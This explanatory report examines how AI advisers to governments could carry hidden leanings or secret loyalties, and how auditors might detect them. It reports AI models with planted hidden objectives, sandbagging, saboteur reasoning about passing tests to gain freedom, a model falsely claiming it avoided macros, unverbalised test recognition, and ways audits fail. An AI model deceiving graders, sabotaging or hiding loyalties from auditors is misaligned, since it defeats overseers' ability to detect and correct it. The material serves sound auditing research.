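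Democratic governments can also apply pressure. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* lists the ways AI companies depend on the American executive branch, including export licences for the chips they need, antitrust enforcement, and defence agreements worth up to $200 million each. Companies in that position learn to anticipate what officials want. If a developer adjusted its model for this reason, there might be no order for a court or journalist to find. The commentary explains the incentive but doesn't show that any American developer has acted on it.

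A model's political leaning is also hard to measure. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six leading models and found that their apparent slant partly reflects sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear, based on who the model infers is asking. If the ministry's model is sycophantic, it may favour retraining when a minister's adviser asks and favour it less when an auditor does. Neither answer would reveal a fixed political position that the developer had chosen.

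### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the word "principal" for the person or body that a secretly loyal model serves. It defines a secret loyalty as one that is intentional and undisclosed, a definition that Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. A model that follows a published rule to protect its developer's reputation is loyal, but not secretly so. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones also require technical defences because their makers design them to escape scrutiny.

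They classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty is active, from a single narrow cue to every situation the model encounters. Action-space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed action to anything it judges useful. If the principal owned a chain of training colleges, the ministry might encounter any of these:

| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
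|---|---|---|
| **Active on a narrow cue** | Recommends the colleges whenever a briefing mentions one particular region | Finds the best way to help the owner whenever a briefing mentions that region |
| **Active in any situation** | Judges in every task whether to recommend the colleges | Looks for ways to help the owner in every task, from tax rules to summaries of complaints |

Testing may never reveal a loyalty that depends on a narrow cue, but such a loyalty also gives the principal fewer opportunities to benefit from it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that researchers have built models with narrow loyalties for study, and that tests of the models' answers seldom detected these loyalties, while checks of the training data reliably did. A broad loyalty could do much more harm, especially in a superintelligent adviser that could find opportunities its principal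 had never thought of. But the model would have to understand the principal's interests and act on them repeatedly without leaving a pattern.

The principal could be a state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares those who might tamper with a model. States have large budgets and great technical skill, and if caught they face diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions. Insiders have fewer resources but already have access to the training systems, and they risk prosecution. Terrorists have less skill and money than states. The comparison also includes a misaligned AI, which might tamper with another model's training.

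Whether secret loyalties are easier to prevent than misalignment is a matter of argument so far. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay about AI systems that conceal their goals, gives several reasons to think so:

- An attacker has to get into the development process from outside, so the developer can restrict access and search its records for traces. Accidental goals come from the process itself.
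- An attacker has a career, money and freedom to lose, so the threat of punishment may deter him. It can't deter a training process.
- The list of plausible principals is fairly short, and auditors can test for loyalty to each one. An accidental goal could be almost anything.
- The attacker has to give the model exactly the goal he wants, which may be very difficult. Any hidden goal is bad for everyone else, but most would be useless to him.

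The essay also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Unlike a training process, an attacker can study the auditors' methods and refine the model until it passes. A loyal model would also have a human ally with money, authority and perhaps other loyal models. The need for precision may not discourage the most ambitious attackers either. The essay suggests that many would accept a 90 per cent risk of an AI takeover for a 10 per cent chance of a loyal superintelligence.

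The argument that the problem is tractable is strongest when the attacker is an outsider or a junior employee. An attacker who runs the company may control the access rules, the records and the people who would investigate him. The Foundation for American Innovation sees a similar problem in government. Officials have good reason to check whether models are loyal to a foreign state or to their developer, but every American body able to evaluate the most advanced models belongs to the executive branch, which could itself be the principal. Buying from a second supplier would help in either case, unless the same principal also had influence over that supplier.

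### Goals of the system itself

A misaligned system might influence people for reasons unrelated to any human's interests. Bostrom argues, as do Bengio and colleagues, that almost any goal would give it a reason to influence the people who can switch it off. The essay on secret loyalties adds that a system with a goal nobody shares has no natural allies, so it would have to manipulate people or make deals with them, whereas a loyal system could rely on its principal's power.

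This argument gives little basis for predicting what such a system would recommend in a particular briefing. The system might favour retraining unemployed workers without caring about them at all, because the minister seemed to want it and a pleased minister would renew the contract. A slant towards the system's own interests might therefore be clearer in its advice about which software to buy, how closely to supervise the system and how many economists to keep on staff.

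If training gave the system a goal that its developer didn't choose, it's possible that nobody would know. No guideline or internal email would record the goal, and the system would have reason to hide it. The same training process might also produce the goal again in the next version.

No published study has shown a deployed model slanting its advice to officials to advance a hidden goal of its own. If researchers found a model that consistently gave self-serving advice, they would still have to rule out simpler explanations before concluding that it had such a goal. For example, a developer that rewards answers users like could produce a model that encourages people to rely on it, even if the model has no plan to gain influence. The argument for misaligned influence therefore depends mostly on what a more capable system with lasting goals would have reason to do. That is a good reason to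 research the problem, but it is weak grounds for accusing today's models.

### Leanings that nobody chose

A model can also slant its work because of what it learned about the subject in training. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested whether agents would draw different conclusions from the same numbers when only the labels changed.

Yang first asked four agents which of several claims they considered more likely. They all thought alcohol a likelier cause of throat cancer than COVID-19 vaccination, for example, and manipulation likelier in Venezuela's 2024 election than in that year's American one. Yang then gave them artificial data to analyse in three fields:

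| Field | Labels for the same data | Question | Correct answer, built into the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Vaccination, "exposure X" or alcohol | Does it increase throat cancer? | Yes |
| Elections | United States, "country X" or Venezuela | Did manipulation shift the margin by more than 0.5 percentage points? | Yes, by about 0.9 points |
| Geopolitics | China and Taiwan, two unnamed places, or Turkey and Cyprus | Is the attacker's chance of decisive success above 50 per cent? | Yes, 58 per cent |

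Each agent analysed ten versions of the data in each field, under all three labels, five times each. There were 1,800 runs in total. The agents could write code and choose their own methods, and nobody told them which answer to reach.

The models' conclusions generally followed their prior beliefs. In the medical task, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, concluded that the exposure caused cancer in 100 per cent of runs when it was labelled alcohol and in 12 per cent when it was labelled vaccination. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception. The labels made little difference to its yes-or-no conclusions in medicine and geopolitics but still affected its work on elections.

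Relying on prior beliefs can be reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the data are three times as likely if an exposure is harmful as if it is harmless. Two people can reason correctly from these data and still disagree. Someone who started at 4 to 1 in favour of harm should end at 12 to 1, or about a 92 per cent chance of harm, while someone who started at 9 to 1 against should end at 3 to 1 against, or a 25 per cent chance of harm.

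But a minister who asks what a study found may not want the model's other beliefs mixed into the answer. If she combines that answer with her own knowledge of retraining, she may count the same background evidence twice. She couldn't correct for this, because the briefing wouldn't mention the model's prior beliefs.

Yang also found signs of motivated reasoning, in which someone searches for or uses evidence selectively to protect a belief. In the medical data, the correct analysis adjusted only for differences between patients that existed before the exposure. A flawed one also adjusted for medical visits and medication afterwards, which made the harm look smaller. Yang then built a second set of data in which the exposure was harmless and the same flawed method made it look harmful. An agent that simply misunderstood the method should have used it equally often in both. The table gives the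 share of runs in which each agent preferred the flawed analysis:

| Agent | Harmful exposure, labelled alcohol | Harmful exposure, labelled vaccination | Harmless exposure, labelled alcohol | Harmless exposure, labelled vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

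When the flawed method hid a harm, Gemini and GLM used it more often if the exposure was labelled vaccination. When the method produced a false harm, they used it only if the label was alcohol. Claude showed a large difference between labels in the first set of data and none in the second. When the exposure was harmful, Claude also ran about four times as many further commands after trying the correct analysis if the label was vaccination, as though it were less likely to accept the result. Yang calls this evidence suggestive, and it comes only from the medical task. The data were artificial, and no human analyst challenged the agents' methods.

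Clearer instructions helped GLM-5.2 but didn't solve the problem. When Yang specified exactly which effect to estimate, the share of vaccination runs that found harm rose from 12 to 28 per cent. When Yang also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure, the share reached 46 per cent, which left the gap between the two labels at 54 percentage points, down from 88.

If the model believed that retraining works, that could explain the ministry's briefing in the same way. It might keep looking for flaws in the three studies that found no gain in employment, but accept the three favourable ones on first reading. The developer wouldn't know unless someone had tested for it, and the working record would show a series of technical choices that each looked defensible.

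It is unclear whether greater capability would make this better or worse. Yang suspects that models built for more complex tasks may need stronger prior beliefs. But GPT-5.6 Sol often applied the same analytical rule whichever conclusion the results supported, so at least some of the problem seems avoidable.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

It can be difficult to tell whether a system's leaning is intended, even when everyone can see it. In July 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Its visible working showed a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for Grok's own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". The Decoder's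 *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches for questions on abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

Grok's system prompt did not instruct it to consult Musk. It instructed it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison's best guess was that Grok had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and so consulted Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok produced a long comparison of the arguments. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended the behaviour.

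Other experts offered different explanations in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. Tim Kellogg, a software architect, thought the behaviour was "baked into the core of Grok" and that the effort to make a truthful AI had somehow led Grok to align its values with Musk's. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, thought it more likely that the model had interpreted a question about its own opinion as a question about the opinions of xAI's leaders. xAI hadn't published a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model, so neither expert could check their explanation.

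xAI's own explanation was close to Willison's. The company said that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. A comment in the revised prompt said this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the underlying model. In the meantime, as Willison reports, xAI added an instruction that Grok's answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

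Kwon and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that a deployed model can favour one person's views. It doesn't meet the definition of a secret loyalty unless somebody intended it. The essay on secret loyalties treats it as a possible accidental loyalty, which might have arisen because agreeing with Musk helped the model earn rewards in training. That would put it between a developer's choice and a leaning that nobody chose.

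An accident seems the most likely explanation. A deliberately hidden loyalty would be badly designed if it showed its searches to every user and could disappear when someone changed "you" to "one" in a question. But xAI had an obvious interest in calling the behaviour accidental, and outsiders couldn't examine the training that produced it. They knew about the behaviour only because the model searched for Musk's views in public posts and displayed the search. If it had already learned those views in training, it could have given the same answers without a search revealing their source.

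### One briefing, five remedies

The ministry's briefing, with its three missing studies and its recommendation to fund retraining, could have come from any of the five sources:

| Source | What might have happened | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A contractor told the model to be constructive about government programmes | Delete the line and require approval for changes |
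| Training choices | The developer rewarded answers that favoured public spending, perhaps to please a government | Have the developer retrain the model or change supplier, and limit government pressure |
| Secret loyalty | The owner of the training colleges had the model trained to help him | Withdraw the model, then find and prosecute those responsible |
| The system's own goal | The model recommended whatever would keep officials relying on it | Stop using it for such decisions until the developer can change how it trains the model |
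| A leaning nobody chose | The model learned that retraining usually works and judged unfavourable studies more harshly | Fix the rules for including and analysing studies before the model sees any results |

Officials who chose the wrong remedy could easily believe they had solved the problem. Telling the model to be balanced might cancel out the contractor's line, but Yang's results suggest that it would only weaken a belief the model had learned in training. A model with a secret loyalty might add the missing studies and help the colleges in some less obvious way.

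Changing supplier would probably remove a loyalty to the college owner, but it would do less to change a belief that retraining works if the new model had learned from the same research.

The ministry could start with the system prompt, because officials can read it in an afternoon and change it easily. But a suspicious instruction there might not be the only cause. The contractor's line might have strengthened a belief already present in the model. If so, the next briefing after the line is removed could include one of the missing studies but still leave out the other two.

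## How hidden influence could be detected

Each choice the ministry's model made in its briefing is defensible on its own, so auditors have to compare many of its answers to check for bias.

### Reports that pass review

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested how much a reader can learn from a finished report. They gave AI agents real data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. They also gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer and told it to analyse the data rigorously, but didn't ask for a particular result. For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the opposing one, producing 160 reports in total.

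Agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions from the same data. On immigration, the gap between them was 72 per cent as large as the gap an earlier study had found between human research teams with opposing views. Yet when a separate AI model checked the reports for serious errors of method, 86 per cent passed, and the pass rate was about the same for both beliefs. Each of 40 reports also went to three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields, and at least two of the three approved 31 of them (78 per cent). The reviewers often disagreed, so passing is a fairly loose standard, but it is close to the one ordinary readers rely on.

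Each agent tried 100 analyses, in ten rounds of ten, and the reviewers saw only the one it chose to report. In the first round, groups with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between them grew as the agents decided what to try next, and grew again when they picked a final analysis. Two agents with opposite beliefs saw essentially the same negative link between immigration and welfare support. One accepted it as a finding, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and kept looking, and either response is defensible.

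A complete analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so someone who wanted a case for retraining that looked sound could commission hundreds and publish the best one. But investigators can pay the same price, which makes it practical to test a model hundreds or thousands of times.

### Swapping the beneficiary

In a paired test, auditors ask the model the same question twice and change only who would benefit from the answer. Suppose they suspect that the model favours a chain of training colleges. They write realistic requests asking whether the chain or a rival should run a retraining programme. In half of the requests the chain has the better record, and in the other half the auditors swap the names. They then count how often the model recommends the provider with the better record under each name. If the model has no leaning, the two counts should be about the same. Yang's experiment,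 which changed "vaccination" to "alcohol" in the same medical data, worked in much the same way.

The number of answers needed depends on how small a shift the auditors want to detect. When the share of answers favouring an option is near 50 per cent, a standard approximation is:

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of answers in each half of the test, p is the share that would favour the option without a leaning, and d is the shift. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift. To detect a shift from 50 to 55 per cent, the auditors need about 1,570 answers in each half. Even if every answer were a full analysis at $1.68, the test would cost about $5,300.

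It becomes much harder if the model shifts its answers only in certain conversations and the auditors don't know which. The average shift shrinks in proportion, and the number of answers grows with the square of that reduction:

| Share of test conversations with the 5-point shift | Average shift | Answers needed in each half |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 points | 1,570 |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 157,000 |
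| 1% | 0.05 points | 15.7 million |

At the same price, the test in the last row would cost about $53 million. If the auditors guessed correctly that the shift occurs only in briefings about one region, they could test only those briefings and would again need 1,570 answers. A tip from an insider about where to look may therefore help auditors more than a large computing budget.

A long list of possible beneficiaries is easier to deal with. If auditors test 100 of them at a 5 per cent threshold and the model favours none, about five tests will indicate favouritism by chance. Auditors can prevent most of these false alarms by requiring stronger evidence in each test, such as a threshold of 0.05 per cent. This changes 1.96 to 3.48 in the formula, so each test needs roughly 3,700 answers in each half.

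But replacing one college's name with another may change more than who benefits, because the model might prefer a real chain of colleges for its reputation or for something else true that the request left out. Auditors could use invented colleges instead, but a model secretly loyal to the real chain's owner might not respond to an invented name. Auditors also have to vary who seems to be asking, since models adjust their political answers to the person they infer is auditing them.

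### What counts as neutral

If a model recommends a chain more often than its rival, it might favour the chain or be prejudiced against the rival. Auditors can add a third, unnamed provider to find out which. It is harder to say how often a fair adviser would recommend retraining itself, and half the time isn't necessarily neutral.

Auditors can avoid this difficulty by using data for which they already know the answer. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data to remove any connection with welfare attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposing conclusions, though their estimates differed by 0.008, compared with 0.020 on the real data. An audit office could give the ministry's model employment records in which retraining has no effect and see whether it finds one.

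For questions with no known answer, Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", the probability that an analysis drawn from the range of plausible ones would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents carry out and log many plausible analyses. Suppose most reasonable analyses show that a retraining programme raises employment by between zero and two percentage points, but the ministry's briefing reports four. The auditors could see from a low m-value that the figure is unusual, even if they could find nothing wrong with the method.

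When Miao and colleagues applied this to the earlier study of human teams, 13.5 per cent of the reported analyses fell among the most extreme 5 per cent, and 1.8 per cent fell among the most extreme 1 per cent. Both shares are higher than one would expect if the teams had chosen at random among plausible analyses. This doesn't prove that any particular team was biased, because an unusual analysis may also be the best one. And because AI agents produced the baseline, a slanted briefing will look typical if those agents share the model's leaning.

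Comparing different companies' models has the same weakness. It may expose a secret loyalty in one model, but not a leaning that the models share. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps between opposing beliefs when they switched their agents from a Claude model to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Auditors can usefully start where models disagree, but agreement is poor evidence that the models are neutral.

### Games with a planted secret

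A black-box audit examines only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box audit also examines the model's internal workings, so it requires the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. Researchers test which approach works by playing auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it.

The best-known auditing game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Their model had learned to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would reward, which included putting chocolate in recipes. Four teams with different kinds of access searched for this objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can't repeat the game once they know the answer. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, there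 are also too few expert auditors for statistically meaningful results. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents as auditors.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws came up. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

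| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Reports from a separate automated test | 30.9% |
| Passages for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model must continue as its own answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
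| Changes to the model's internal activity intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on models trained harder not to confess. Trying to make models honest backfired because it often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted effort on them. In the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

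Even these results may overstate how well the methods work. An auditor who submits ten accusations to a regulator and is right about one has not really solved the case. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that behaviours added by narrow extra training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

Human auditors can still notice things that automated ones miss. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher with two hours to examine the results classified all five models correctly. The agent had almost always recognised sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its report identified only one of the saboteurs because averaging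 scores over thousands of conversations obscured the evidence.

A leaning would probably leave the opposite kind of evidence. The ministry's auditors might read the 50 most suspicious briefings and find nothing wrong, even though the briefings on average clearly favoured funding. An audit that looks only at the worst cases, or only at averages, will miss one of these problems. The saboteurs in this experiment also did not try to hide.

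*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which auditors tried to detect models that deliberately performed below their ability. The models evaded black-box tests by imitating weaker models, while harmless oddities in other models caused false alarms. Simple detectors trained on the models' internal activity showed promise, but the auditors had trouble interpreting and validating them, and didn't trust the results. Further training did work, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the hidden ability completely. If the ministry's model is deliberately failing to find unfavourable studies, training it on one complete review might make it report them, but somebody would first have to produce a review that they knew was complete.

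### Translating a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information that may never appear in its output. Researchers have several ways to read them. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into recurring components that people can label. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models, called activation oracles, that are trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But a question can suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the model was thinking about a college's owner, the oracle may say yes only because that is plausible.

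*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to explain a model's activations without asking questions. The method trains two modified copies of the model under investigation. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The usual score is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and the paper's reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

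They tried the method on a version of the model from Marks's game. Auditing agents given these descriptions could sometimes find the root cause of the model's behaviour without seeing any training data, which earlier work on the model had needed. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts the success rate at 12 to 15 per cent, four to five times the baseline. That improves on a low baseline, but an auditor who relied on the method would still usually fail.

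The descriptions are also partly invented. A description of a text about a Korean dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was more reliable than the details, and that claims repeated at several points in a text were more likely to be true. The reconstruction score compares lists of numbers and not claims, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, so a high score doesn't show that a description is true.

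*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains that training rewards a description for helping to rebuild one activation, but does not require it to rule out false accounts of that activation. Denamganaï used the rebuilding model as a stand-in for a human monitor and had it choose between accounts. It chose the true account over accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the false account differed from the true one in a single claim, it chose the true one only 60.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with just 35 of these comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance.

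The ministry's auditors would need to make this kind of fine distinction. "The model left out three studies because they were weak" and "the model left out three studies because they were unfavourable" differ by one word. Denamganaï tested one released pair of models, only on claims about the content of a conversation, so his result doesn't show how well the method handles claims about motives. Those would probably be harder to check, since nobody can look up a motive.

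Comparing two models can make the search easier. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by describing how each model's activations differed from those of the original model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar approach that uses other models as the reference. Researchers gave two models hidden objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert, and looked for internal activity that they couldn't explain using the reference models. This activity was 5 to 22 times stronger, on average, in conversations that brought out the objective than in ordinary ones.

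A ministry that suspected its contractor of altering a model could use these comparisons if it had the original. The comparisons would not detect a bias already in the original, because subtracting one model from the other would remove the evidence.

### Training data and working records

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports 2026 tests in which checks of training data were better than questioning alone at finding narrow planted loyalties. *AI Integrity* recommends that developers filter their data for suspicious content, keep auditable records of where it came from, and log changes in a form that nobody can edit without detection. It describes all these defences as underdeveloped.

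Finding a few bad documents in an enormous collection is difficult. If one document in a million is suspect, auditors who read 10,000 at random have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one, so they need some idea of what to search for. In the experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents that could search only the general text from the first stage of training often found the source of the problem almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later stages did worse, because they assumed the fault lay there and spent their time on it.

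Descriptions of a model's internal activity can give investigators a hypothesis they lacked. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and descriptions of its internal activity kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training questions into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched. This is probably the most convincing use of the method so far, because the final evidence was a set of training examples that anyone with access could read.

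If nobody planted a bias, there may be no incriminating document for auditors to find. If most published work on retraining is favourable, auditors can count the articles, but they can't tell from the count how much the model learned from each. A record of how the model produced the briefing would be more useful. Miao and colleagues could see the gap between opposing agents develop only because they had logged all 100 analyses that each agent tried. The ministry could require its model to log every search it ran and every study it opened. Auditors could then see whether it had opened the three missing studies and what it did next. The list of actions is more reliable than the model's stated reasons for them, because other software can record the actions independently.

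### Measuring the effect on people

A model might have a leaning that its users ignore, or influence them greatly in ways that an audit of its answers doesn't capture. A randomised trial measures the influence directly. Audits could copy the experiment on farm analysts, in which a coin flip decided what the agent would favour. A ministry could randomly assign officials to versions of a model that favour different options, give everyone the same evidence, and compare their recommendations.

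The formula for paired tests also applies to experiments with people, but participants are harder to obtain than automated answers. Reliably detecting a gap as large as the one in the farm analysts' final recommendations (54 versus 36 per cent) would take about 120 people in each group, but that experiment had only 50 in total. Detecting a five-point effect would take more than 3,000 officials across both groups, and few ministries could spare that many.

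A trial that compares two versions of the model measures how far people follow a leaning in its advice. To measure the influence of the model as a whole, the ministry would need a group that works without it, and centralisation makes such a group hard to find. Once every department, newspaper and university uses the same model, even officials who never use it themselves will have picked up its leanings from other people. Governments could keep a comparison group by introducing a model to randomly chosen offices first and measuring the results before extending it to the rest.

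Conversation logs are much easier to study and cover real decisions, but they may not show whether a system influenced those decisions. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) gives the example of two customers whose AI agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, but the bookings look identical, so the hotel can't tell from them whether to invest in soundproofing or transport.

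Suppose two kinds of customer both take one action 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent of the time. A proposed change would reduce value by 0.3 units for each customer of the first kind and increase it by 0.5 for each of the second. The log of their actions looks the same whatever the mix of customers, so the average effect could lie anywhere from −0.3 to +0.5, and more entries would not narrow that range. Similarly, a log showing that officials usually accept a model's advice is consistent both with advice that changes their minds and with advice that matches what they already thought.

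The remedy is to record people's preferences and views as well as the system's actions. In Gupta's simulated tasks, logs of actions alone left nine comparisons unresolved for each of two models. When the models also reported the customer's main preference, three of the nine could be resolved, and a simple program that read the preferences directly resolved seven. The study had one author, invented preferences and no human participants, so the principle matters more than the exact figures. Asking officials for their own view first, the precaution suggested after the farm experiment, would also give auditors information they could not get from any amount of later conversation.

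### Models that recognise tests

A system that can tell when it is being tested can give auditors balanced answers and still give a minister slanted ones. Some of this ability already exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6's activations during 16 evaluations. They examined descriptions of the activations at 50 points in each transcript, and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed recognition in more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of the evaluations. In 7 of those 10, its written output never mentioned that it might be in a test.

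Dubach reports an estimated test-recognition rate of 26 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, while Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives a rate below 1 per cent for real conversations with users. The method can't show exactly how often a model recognises a test, partly because the choice of 50 points was arbitrary. But the measure rose or fell as expected when researchers altered the model's internal activity to make recognition more or less likely.

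One of the saboteur models in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment shows how a model might use this ability. When a supposed employee demanded an unauthorised release, the model considered whether the request was a test and noted that refusing would build trust and might give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. The researchers knew about this reasoning only because the model had written it down.

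Auditors can respond by making tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the requests in 11 evaluations, such as by turning a chemistry exam question into a casual message from someone in a laboratory. Measured recognition of the tests fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. A ministry could go further and mix its tests with genuine requests. If the model can't tell which are which, it can't favour the colleges without risking discovery.

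A superintelligent adviser would be harder to fool, particularly in a paired test, because half of the requests attribute one college's record to another and a system that had the real records would detect the mismatch. Auditors could use new proposals that have no record, or change details that only the ministry knows. These methods would work for as long as the ministry had information the model lacked.

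### Reasoning that people can't read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can learn a lot from it. But the text may leave out important reasoning (*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer ones). It used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever graded the task, but nothing it wrote mentioned a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar unwritten reasoning about a grader during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

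Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether such descriptions reflect something that affects the model's behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the edited text back into activations and used the difference to adjust the model, which then gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, but the task was very simple.

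The method may become less reliable as models improve. The part that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so auditors of a deceptive superintelligence would be relying on a modified copy of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer that training rewards this copy for conveying what is in the activation, so it may describe the activation accurately even when the original model would not. But the descriptions are short, and they already fail to capture 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. If a superintelligence's reasons could not be expressed briefly in English, the descriptions might leave out the information the auditors needed.

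Dubach also warns that the method is reliable only while the model under investigation is frozen. If a developer kept retraining a model until the descriptions looked harmless, the retraining might remove the leaning, or it might only teach the model to represent the leaning in a way that the descriptions no longer revealed.

### Auditors who can be persuaded

Auditors who question a very persuasive system may believe its explanation. Nobody has shown that a current model can talk a professional auditor out of a correct finding, but the farm analysts often repeated their agent's arguments as their own. AI auditors are easily led too. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent reports from another test, which no one had designed to mislead it. The agent then questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up ideas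 from the reports.

Auditors can protect themselves by deciding in advance what they will count. In a paired test, they need only record which provider each briefing recommends, without asking the model why. If there are too many briefings to read, another model can sort them while people check a sample. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the software they used to identify test recognition. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the software's 97 per cent of the time.

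Auditors could still count recommendations if the model were far more intelligent than they are, because anyone can see which college a briefing names. Choosing what to test would be harder, because the auditors would have to think of the colleges, the region and the missing studies themselves. They would be tempted to ask the ministry's model for suggestions.

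## What would have to be disclosed, and to whom

Auditors would have to guess less if the ministry and the model's developer kept records and shared them with people who could use them. The briefing could be slanted because of a line in the system prompt, a payment from the training colleges or an unannounced update, and auditors might not discover any of these by testing the model's answers.

### What an outsider would need

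Suppose the ministry ends a wage subsidy to pay for the retraining programme, and a welder who loses the subsidy wants to know why. He first needs to know that a model drafted the options, because otherwise he has no reason to ask about it. An auditor who takes up his complaint needs to know which version of the model wrote the briefing, what its standing instructions were and whether it had changed since the last audit. A journalist would want to know who had a financial interest in the result.

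| What to disclose | Who could use it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer means the model to behave | Auditors and the public | Object to the aim, or compare it with test results |
| System prompts, with the dates of changes | Users and auditors | Run the model with and without a suspicious line |
| Sponsors and other financial interests | Users and the public | Discount the advice, and suggest which beneficiaries to test for |
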